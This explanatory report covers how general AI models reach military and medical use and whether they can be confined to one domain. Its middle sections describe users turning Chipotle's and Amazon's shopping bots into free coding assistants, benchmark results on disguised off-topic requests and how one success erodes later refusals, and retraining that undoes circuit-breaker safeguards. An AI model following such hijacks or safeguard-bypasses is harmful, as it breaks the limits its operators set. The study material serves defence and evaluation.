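Consumers' conversations probably contributed little to the first versions of Claude that the Pentagon used. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had opted in, and by then the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov for six months. Later versions may have learned from more consumer data. Consumers' chats are more likely to have contributed to Gemini and ChatGPT, whose developers train on them by default, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published a measurement of how much this training improved the models on GenAI.mil.

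Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whereas most of OpenAI's in 2025 came from consumers, who also helped it attract investors. Consumer AI clearly gave the Pentagon a choice of finished products and a workforce that already knew how to use a chatbot.

### Whisper in the consulting room

The speech model Whisper reached medicine without a contract of this kind. OpenAI released it in September 2022 as a free download under a licence that allowed almost any use. In the documentation, OpenAI recommended against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", but the licence did not make this recommendation binding.

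Whisper's best-known fault is sometimes writing sentences nobody spoke. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Careless Whisper*, using 13,140 short clips from interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Because the inventions tended to change from one run to the next, the researchers transcribed the clips twice in spring 2023 and checked by hand where the two versions differed by several words. This method would miss an invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate may have been higher.

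A little over 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses seemed to be one cause, since Whisper predicts likely words and may keep predicting them when nobody is talking. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or a false association. In one clip, a speaker said a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper turned this into a story in which he killed several people.

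A 1% risk per clip adds up over an appointment, which contains many clips. If each of 60 clips independently has a 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. This is only an illustration, because conversations in clinics differ from the study's interviews and Whisper has changed since 2023.

In October 2024 Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a note-taking tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.) The tool had transcribed an estimated seven million appointments. Nabla had trained the model further on medical language and expected doctors to review each note. But it deleted the recordings, citing data safety, so doctors who later doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio. It is not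 known how much invented text remained in the notes after doctors reviewed them.

Whisper depended little on any consumer product. Google had needed people to call GOOG-411 so that it could collect their speech, but OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the web. Ordinary people presumably recorded some of that audio, although OpenAI did not list its sources. The model spread to clinics because it was good, free and easy to build on.

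### ChatGPT and Claude for health care

People were asking general chatbots about their health before AI companies released medical versions. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. On January 7 the company announced ChatGPT Health, a separate part of the consumer app where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for hospitals, followed the next day, and its first customers included Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on January 11.

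For these products, the companies mainly changed what surrounds the model. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT Health conversations separate from other chats and does not use them to train its main models. The hospital products come with the contracts and controls that US patient privacy law requires. Anthropic connected Claude to databases of diagnosis codes and of the treatments that Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, covers. OpenAI's hospital version can cite medical studies and follow a hospital's own guidelines.

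Both companies still built on their general models. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as support for medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic's rules require a qualified professional to review Claude's output before anyone uses it for a medical decision. As with Claude Gov, these conditions depend largely on users following them, because the model can produce a diagnosis regardless of the terms of use.

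OpenAI also worked on the model's medical answers, with the help of more than 260 doctors. They contributed to HealthBench, a test with 5,000 conversations, for which they wrote over 48,000 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. A second model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

score = points earned ÷ maximum possible points

where the maximum counts only the positive criteria. Take an invented question about chest pain. Advising an ambulance earns 10 points, asking about breathlessness earns 5, and saying that the pain is probably harmless costs 8. An answer that recommends an ambulance but also calls the pain harmless, without asking about breathlessness, scores (10 − 8) ÷ 15, or 13%.

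Patients often cannot tell whether an answer is right, so the assistant's medical skill probably came more from these doctors than from consumers' reactions. OpenAI may also have trained on some health questions from consumers' earlier chats, but it has not reported how much these improved its medical answers. Consumer use most clearly affected demand. Millions of people were already using a general assistant for a high-stakes purpose, and the companies built products around that use.

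OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, have reached health care customers too. A Dot that misfiles a message in a consumer's inbox usually causes only a nuisance, but in a clinic the message may be from someone who needs urgent help.

### From Cursor's users to Grok?

The code editor Cursor has a documented method for training models on programmers' reactions, and it now has a partner that sells AI to the military. In April 2026, two months after merging with xAI, Musk's rocket company SpaceX agreed to help Cursor train coding models. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration.

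SpaceX chose to buy Cursor only days after SpaceX's shares began trading. Techzine (2026) reported that SpaceX expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter. Cursor had said that a shortage of computing power was holding back its own models, and SpaceX had plenty of computing power. In return, xAI, which had lost dozens of engineers, would get skilled staff, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. None of these reports mentions users' data as part of the exchange. Access to that data would obviously appeal to a company trying to catch up in coding, but this is an inference from Cursor's business that neither company has confirmed.

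The two companies were already training a model together. SpaceX planned to release it in Cursor and in Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, The Stack reported. Separately, the Pentagon offers Grok for Government on GenAI.mil through Starshield AI. The Air Force's Personnel Center announcement *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists features including adaptive reasoning modes and customisable workspaces, but does not identify the jointly trained model as part of the service.

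| Link | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Programmers' use left data behind | Yes, Cursor records how users respond to suggestions |
| The developer put the data into a model | Yes for Composer, Cursor's own model; not shown for Grok |
| The model improved | Modestly for Composer 1.5; not reported for the joint model |
| The model entered a high-stakes setting | Grok is available to the military; not shown for the joint model |

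Each of the four links is true of some model, but no single model has been shown to pass through all of them. Cursor might have contributed only engineers and methods to the joint model. Even if SpaceX trained the joint model on programmers' reactions, the version of Grok on GenAI.mil may be a different model, and staff there may use it mostly for paperwork.

xAI won its Pentagon contract nine months before the agreement with Cursor, so programmers' use of Cursor cannot explain how Grok first reached the military, though it might improve later versions. Most of those programmers would not be consumers in the usual sense, since Cursor sells mainly to businesses, and more than 3,000 customers each pay at least $100,000 a year. Confirming that Cursor's users helped improve the military's AI would require SpaceX to disclose that it trained the joint model on their data, and the Pentagon to say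 which model it uses and for what work.

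## Can a model or product be kept to one domain?

Developers adapted general assistants for hospitals and armed forces mostly by changing what surrounds the model. They can use similar measures to confine a general model to a narrow role. They can instead limit the model itself, so that its weights lack the unwanted skill.

A user who gets past a product's instructions may gain access to everything the general model can do, but this helps very little with a skill the model never learned.

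### Terms of use and case-by-case approval

Terms of use are the easiest limit to impose, but they mainly give a company grounds to act after someone has broken them. In March 2026 developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, also answered coding questions. Wright's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026) describes how one of them, Rob Dezendorf, connected the bot to a coding tool so that people could program with it for free. Chipotle's terms forbade altering the service except as needed for its "intended purpose". A law professor told Wright that damages would be hard to quantify, because the bot was open to the public and the extra use barely affected Chipotle's costs. Chipotle ended the practice by changing its software.

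OpenAI tried stricter control with GPT-3, a language model it opened to selected developers in June 2020. Developers had to apply for access and submit each app for approval before launching it. OpenAI could also attach conditions. In 2021 it asked the game designer Jason Rohrer to add filters and monitoring to Project December, a site for creating chatbots, where one man had modelled a bot on his dead fiancée. Rohrer refused, and OpenAI withdrew his access.

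Approval let OpenAI consider a use before the public was exposed to it, which monitoring cannot do. But reviewers saw the planned product, not what its users would later type, and each app took time to review. That was manageable in March 2021, when OpenAI counted about 300 apps. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. In November 2022, it stopped requiring developers to register their apps and relied on monitoring instead. It released ChatGPT, which people could use for almost anything, the same month.

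### Keeping a shop assistant on topic

Most companies that want a single-purpose assistant now write instructions for a general model. Amazon's shopping assistant was called Rufus until May 2026, when it became Alexa for Shopping. Amazon says it draws on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model that uses its product catalogue and customer reviews. In March 2026 a user advertised the assistant on X as a way to use Claude for free. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that customers were getting Amazon's assistant to answer questions unrelated to shopping, and that it was still answering them later that month.

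Outsiders can't tell which of the models wrote those answers. But a system that knew only about products and reviews could not have given them, so the model behind the shopping interface already had general abilities. The analyst Ian Jacobs, who supplied one of the examples, advises companies to enforce an assistant's scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt".

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well instructions alone keep a model to one domain. The researchers gave each model 21 sets of instructions, each making it an assistant for a particular job, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The instructions listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, with examples of both. The researchers then sent it three kinds of request: relevant questions, plain exam questions from other subjects, and the same exam questions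 reworded to look relevant. The table shows the English results for some of the models, in percent.

| Model | Relevant requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
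| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

On average, the twelve open models in the main comparison refused about 70% of plain off-topic requests but 26% of disguised ones. The best closed models did far better, so the weakness is not inherent in all language models.

An assistant can also stay on topic by refusing too much, as Mistral did when it turned away more than a quarter of relevant requests. The researchers therefore combine the two goals in one score,

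S = 2AR / (A + R)

where A is the share of relevant requests the model accepts and R is its average refusal rate for the two kinds of off-topic request. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97, GPT-5 89 and Llama-3.3 54.

A persistent user may get past even a high refusal rate. If a model refuses 95.2% of disguised questions and a user makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and one success may make the next easier. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for others fell from 68.9% to 2.8%.

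Placing a reminder of the instructions after the user's message raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate for disguised requests from 4.2% to 85.4% and hardly affected its answers to relevant requests. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, accepted only 56.6% of relevant requests, down from 96.7%. A company would have to test such a fix on its own model and customers.

The off-topic questions in this study were harmless, and newer models may follow instructions better. Lei and colleagues also tested only instructions, but a company can add a separate filter that checks each message before the model answers. Still, their results suggest that instructions are enough to keep most customers on topic but not to stop someone who wants the model to do something else.

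### Restricting who could use Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used a stronger limit for Claude Mythos Preview, its model with unusual security skills. It left the model's general abilities in place but restricted who could use them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in important software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, considered the restriction necessary.

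Anthropic gave 12 founding organisations and roughly 40 operators of critical infrastructure access to Mythos Preview, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's system card, says that Anthropic monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests. A partner could presumably have used the model for other work, such as drafting a marketing plan. Keeping it to defensive work therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and monitoring them.

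By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

The restriction cost money and delayed other uses. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups, according to Value the Markets' *Claude Mythos Preview*. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since that is their value at its selling price. Anthropic also gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, who went without a better model for work unrelated to security.

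Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50 per million tokens. Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) notes that access had previously been limited because of the model's ability to find security flaws.

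Anthropic replaced the limit on users with a limit on topics. Some requests to Fable 5, including certain ones about computer security, go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. This filter restricts users less than a shop assistant's instructions do, because it excludes a few subjects and permits the rest. But keeping the public from the model's strongest security skills now depends on the filter recognising dangerous requests.

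Selected defenders got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. This restriction on access has lasted longer. On November 30, almost eight months after the first announcement, Anthropic offered the newer Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

Restricting access works well while one company has both the strongest model and sole control of its weights. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which gives a rough idea of how long that might last. Defenders can use that time to fix software, but restricting access doesn't stop another developer from training a similar model and giving its weights away.

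### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

A developer could avoid these problems by building a model that is good at one thing and can't do anything else. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigated two obstacles to this: some narrow skills are hard to learn from narrow data, and skills inside a trained model are hard to separate.

To study the first obstacle, they invented a task in which the learner has to say whether the number of ones in a hidden selection of bits is odd or even. Each example had 64 bits, each either 0 or 1, and four switches. Each switch stood for a different group of four bits. With one switch on, the network had to give the parity of that group, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sum is 3 and the answer is 1. With all four switches on, the answer depended on all 16 bits:

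y = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

where p₁ to p₄ are the parities of the groups and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two.

The researchers trained 40 networks only on the 16-bit task, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the 16-bit task and the four small ones. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit task, most of them within 200 million examples, a tenth of the number given to the first group.

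Parity explains much of the difference. A rule that uses only 15 of the 16 correct bits predicts parity no better than a coin toss, so the network cannot improve step by step. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four small tasks can already compute p₁ to p₄ and only needs to combine them.

Some valuable skills may be built in the same way. A model that reads medical histories needs grammar, arithmetic and a sense of time, and it might learn these more easily from ordinary text than from clinical notes. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in practice. They also note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

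### Cutting a skill out of a general model

If broad training is necessary, a developer might train a general model and then remove the skills the product doesn't need. In the toy networks, skills were often spread across many neurons and entangled with one another, which makes them harder to remove than if each had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, then tried to keep one skill and remove the other by pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter least to the wanted task. When they pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. The outcome varied greatly with the random starting point of training.

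They had more success when they first retrained the network on the wanted task with a penalty for using many neurons. This training minimises

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

where L is the error on the wanted task, g is the group of weights θ belonging to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes it worthwhile to reduce a neuron's weights to zero together. After this step the researchers could prune the network further, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

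On more realistic tasks, they compared pruning with distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network achieved this with fewer neurons and less data than distillation or training from scratch. The other two methods could not reliably reach the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

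The second task was to predict text in Python files. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and retrained what was left. The pruned models again did better for a given size and amount of data, but the researchers call this result tentative because they had not fully tuned every method.

Removing parts of Llama at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model has no compact set of "Python neurons" to keep. The researchers also didn't test whether the pruned digit and language models had lost their other skills. The two experiments therefore show an efficient way to make a small specialized model, but a developer could not rely on them as evidence that the model is harmless.

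Michaud and colleagues leave open whether strong narrow models are possible in some fields. If a general model is a large collection of separate procedures, a developer should be able to extract the ones needed for a job. If its ability comes from one unified method of reasoning, a narrow version may always be weaker than the general model.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took the more modest approach of training general models on data from which they had removed one dangerous subject, knowledge related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which were about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. A small language model could then select which of these to remove, but in the strictest version the researchers removed them all. Filtering took less than 1% of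 the computation used for training.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They tested the models with questions about biology that is related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. They had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

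In a harder test, the researchers checked whether someone with the weights could restore the missing knowledge. They retrained the filtered models on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but did not affect the filtered models.

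10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, since the documents and questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers included a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but even together they did not withstand an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore find some of what its developer left out, although a person could search for the same pages.

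It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. The study's models were not competitive with others of their size, and the tests covered factual knowledge, not practical help. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Security skills would probably be harder to filter out than the biology in this study because they overlap heavily with programming. A developer might have to remove much of the data that makes the model good at programming.

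### Weather, proteins and finance

Some systems are built to do only one task. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes two descriptions of the world's weather, six hours apart, and predicts the weather six hours later. Repeating this 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. It was trained on 39 years of weather records and has fewer than 37 million weights. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts its three-dimensional shape. Neither can draft an email or attack a server, because neither can take such a request as input or produce a response to it as output.

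A narrow system can still be dangerous within its own field. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported changing a drug-design model to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours the model, still only designing molecules, proposed 40,000 that met their threshold.

General models have gone furthest in replacing specialised ones in language work. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model on data that was about half financial. Researchers soon found that GPT-4, without special training in finance, did better on several financial tasks. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent system in any domain was now a general one, and that most domain-specific models were general models with further training.

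Weather models can be kept to one domain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own specialised AI model into daily operation in February 2025, because forecasting depends on decades of measurements and a fixed form of output, and a chatbot's broad knowledge adds little to either. The separation between specialised and general models is less clear in protein research, because general models can write code, run specialised tools and propose designs themselves.

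General models may therefore use many specialised systems as tools instead of replacing them. A scientist would ask an agent to design a protein, and the agent would call a structure model to check its ideas. The combined system would be broader than the structure model, which would stay as narrow as before.

### When does a domain limit hold?

A system can cause a particular harm only if it has the necessary skill, someone is able to use that skill, and the output reaches the outside world. A domain limit can hold if it reliably removes any one of these conditions. The three kinds of limit need different tests and fail in different ways.

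| Condition | How to test it | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is absent | Retrain the model on the subject and see how quickly it learns | New training data, or documents supplied in the prompt |
| Access is controlled | Check who has the weights and who can log in | Theft, a shared account, or a decision to sell more widely |
| Affordances are missing | List every tool, account and permission | A new connection, or a person who carries out the model's suggestion |

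A refusal is weak evidence that the first condition is met, because a model may refuse questions it could answer well. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining test is much more informative, but outsiders can run it only if they have the weights or the developer's help. Releasing the weights lets outsiders run the test, but the second condition can then never be met.

The conditions also affect one another. For example, web search is an affordance, but it can partly make up for missing knowledge. A developer who has removed a subject from the training data therefore needs to check again whether the product is limited to its domain each time it gains a new source of documents.

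For programming, Amazon's shopping assistant meets neither of the first two conditions, because its underlying models can write code and any customer can open the app. If the assistant cannot run code, its programming mistakes remain text on a screen. But a customer can copy the code and run it elsewhere, so withholding tools from an assistant protects much better against its own errors than against a person who means harm.

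## Does the law keep data and models to the purpose they were made for?

A company can remove its own technical limits at any time, but legal limits still apply after its business changes. In the EU, the AI Act regulates products mainly by the use their makers intend, and data-protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data.

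### How the AI Act uses intended purpose

The AI Act calls a company a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. The system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents (European Commission, *Article 3*).

A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. That list covers areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

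The European Commission's *Employment* shows that whether software is high-risk under the EU AI Act can depend on who uses it. Software that compares CVs with a job description to rank applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, but software that makes the same comparison to help an applicant improve their CV is not. The same model could do both jobs. Even in recruitment, the Act exempts some narrow tasks, such as finding a time for an interview.

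Armed forces are largely outside these rules. The Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A targeting assistant built only for a defence ministry is therefore exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it were also sold to the police. National security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site.

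### Duties that stay with the model

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, whatever product they end up in. Providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer can't avoid these duties by keeping the model inside its own app, because selling a product that contains a model normally counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

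As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the many products built on it. Its provider must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

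A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the higher threshold. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without data on biological threats needed about 2.3 × 10²², which is below both.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk, and the number of registered users is one of the criteria. A popular consumer app can therefore lead to stricter duties for the provider of its underlying model, even if every use of the app is low-stakes.

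A company that adapts someone else's model seldom takes on these duties. Commission guidance from July 2025, described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, sets the indicative threshold for doing so at a third of the computation used to train the original model. A hospital supplier adding medical vocabulary would normally use far less. The supplier may still be the provider of a high-risk system, because duties for the model and for the product apply separately.

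### Which rules apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models released since that date | August 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 |
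| General-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to show compliance weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only gave the EU more time.

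For now, the EU enforces its rules on general-purpose models but not most of the rules that apply only to high-risk uses. Some older products will stay exempt for longer, because a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### A travel chatbot that screens job applicants

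Suppose a small company sells a chatbot for travel advice, built on a large developer's general-purpose model. A hotel chain buys it to plan staff trips. In January 2028, after the recruitment rules have taken effect, the chain's personnel department starts giving it CVs and asking for the ten best applicants.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Ranking job applicants is high-risk, while planning business trips isn't (the Commission uses a very similar tool as an example).

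| | While it plans trips | Once it ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; safety testing if the model poses systemic risk | The same, plus a written agreement with the hotel chain on information and technical access |
| Chatbot company | Make clear to users that they are talking to an AI; support its staff's understanding of AI | No longer the provider of the screening system; must help the hotel chain comply, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk changes |
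| Hotel chain | Support its staff's understanding of AI | A provider's duties, including risk management, accuracy testing, documentation, human oversight and registration; also a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the system |

The chatbot company's help must include technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing, unless the company had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the hotel chain would have to prove that a product it didn't build is fit for recruitment, without the documents it needs. The chain would probably have to stop using the chatbot this way, so the seller's restriction can keep the chatbot out of recruitment even though it is still able to rank CVs.

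This only works if someone notices the new use. Applicants may never learn that a travel chatbot was used to reject them, and the personnel department may not know that it has broken any rules. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer who calls the provision a potential "massive time bomb", because companies could become providers without realising it. It is also unclear how much a company must do before it counts as having changed a system's purpose. One manager pasting in a few CVs is different from a department adopting the practice, and the Commission is still preparing guidelines on Article 25.

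The result could be different if the hotel chain had used a general assistant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of such a tool determines its purpose and may therefore take on the provider's duties. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, the seller may have those duties from the start. If a company presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertisements show the assistant ranking applicants.

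That reading would make it harder for developers to sell an assistant for every purpose while leaving customers responsible for the serious ones. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Data has a purpose, but does a model?

The hotel chain also has to follow data-protection law. Applicants sent their CVs to get a job, so the chain may use them to choose staff. If the chatbot company also trains a model on the CVs, it is using them for a different purpose.

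The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, they must consider how closely the old and new purposes are related, what people could expect when they gave the data, how sensitive it is, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards exist. The rule is looser for scientific research and statistics.

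Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, note that companies rarely collect purchase histories or loyalty card records to train models. They usually think of training after they already hold the data. AI developers partly avoid the problem of adding a new purpose later by naming model training in their terms from the start. But a purpose as broad as improving the company's products rules out very few uses of the data.

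Purpose limitation applies less clearly once training is over, because the GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. A model's weights usually don't refer to anyone in particular, although some models can reproduce parts of their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators have to assess how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. If the risk is negligible, the GDPR no longer restricts who may have the model, but it applies again when a user enters another person's data.

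Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, illustrate the gap with the example of a university hospital. Psychiatric patients there let researchers use their medical records and voice recordings to develop a model that recognises depression and anxiety from speech. The researchers anonymise the data, and the model stores nothing that identifies a patient. They can then sell the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to its hotline to estimate applicants' risk.

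The insurer needs a legal basis for analysing each caller's voice, and will probably ask for consent, but people who need insurance can hardly refuse. Most of the people harmed are also not the patients whose data trained the model, so they gain nothing from protections for those patients' privacy. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that already offers employers software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices.

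Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that organisations should be allowed to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The insurer then couldn't use the hospital's model or build it into a larger one. It also couldn't buy the anonymous recordings and train its own model, because anyone who trains on a dataset would have to prove what it was originally for. Developers whose models could have high-risk secondary uses would register with a public authority.

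Critics of purpose limitation have long objected that research with large datasets depends on finding things nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would help research by protecting its results from abuse. Patients may well be more willing to donate recordings if they know an insurer can never use the resulting model.

That reply is convincing for the hospital, where the data is sensitive and the purpose is narrow, but it is much less helpful for general-purpose models. People wrote the web pages in a typical training set for millions of different reasons, so a strict rule would prohibit almost any model trained on them. It could also block good uses, such as search and rescue robots that learned to move from game clips. But if "building a general-purpose model" counted as a purpose, the rule would hardly restrict anything.

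The rule could still make a difference for consumer apps with a clear purpose. Before licensing its positioning model for military use, Niantic Spatial would have had to show that such use fitted the purpose for which Pokémon Go players scanned their towns. Whether it could show this would depend on how broadly the company had described that purpose to players in 2021.

### Ordering a company to delete a model

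An FTC deletion order applies to the model itself, unlike the GDPR's rule on purposes. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to destroy data it had taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data. The FTC's 2021 order against Ever extended this remedy to face recognition.

In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled FTC allegations that Kurbo, its diet app for children, had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to delete any models or algorithms built "in whole or in part" with that data. Without that wording, a company could keep a model built with improperly collected data by mixing in other data.

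The remedy is valuable because a fine alone may be cheaper than collecting the data lawfully. If a company spends $10 million on a model and expects to earn $50 million from it, a $5 million fine leaves it $35 million ahead. Losing the model before it earns anything would eliminate that gain.

Deletion is harder to enforce when others hold copies. In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had falsely identified customers as shoplifters. The chain had to delete the images and any algorithms built with them, and tell third parties to delete their copies. This can work if the company knows who has copies and they cooperate, but not if the copies are of a model whose weights anyone can download.

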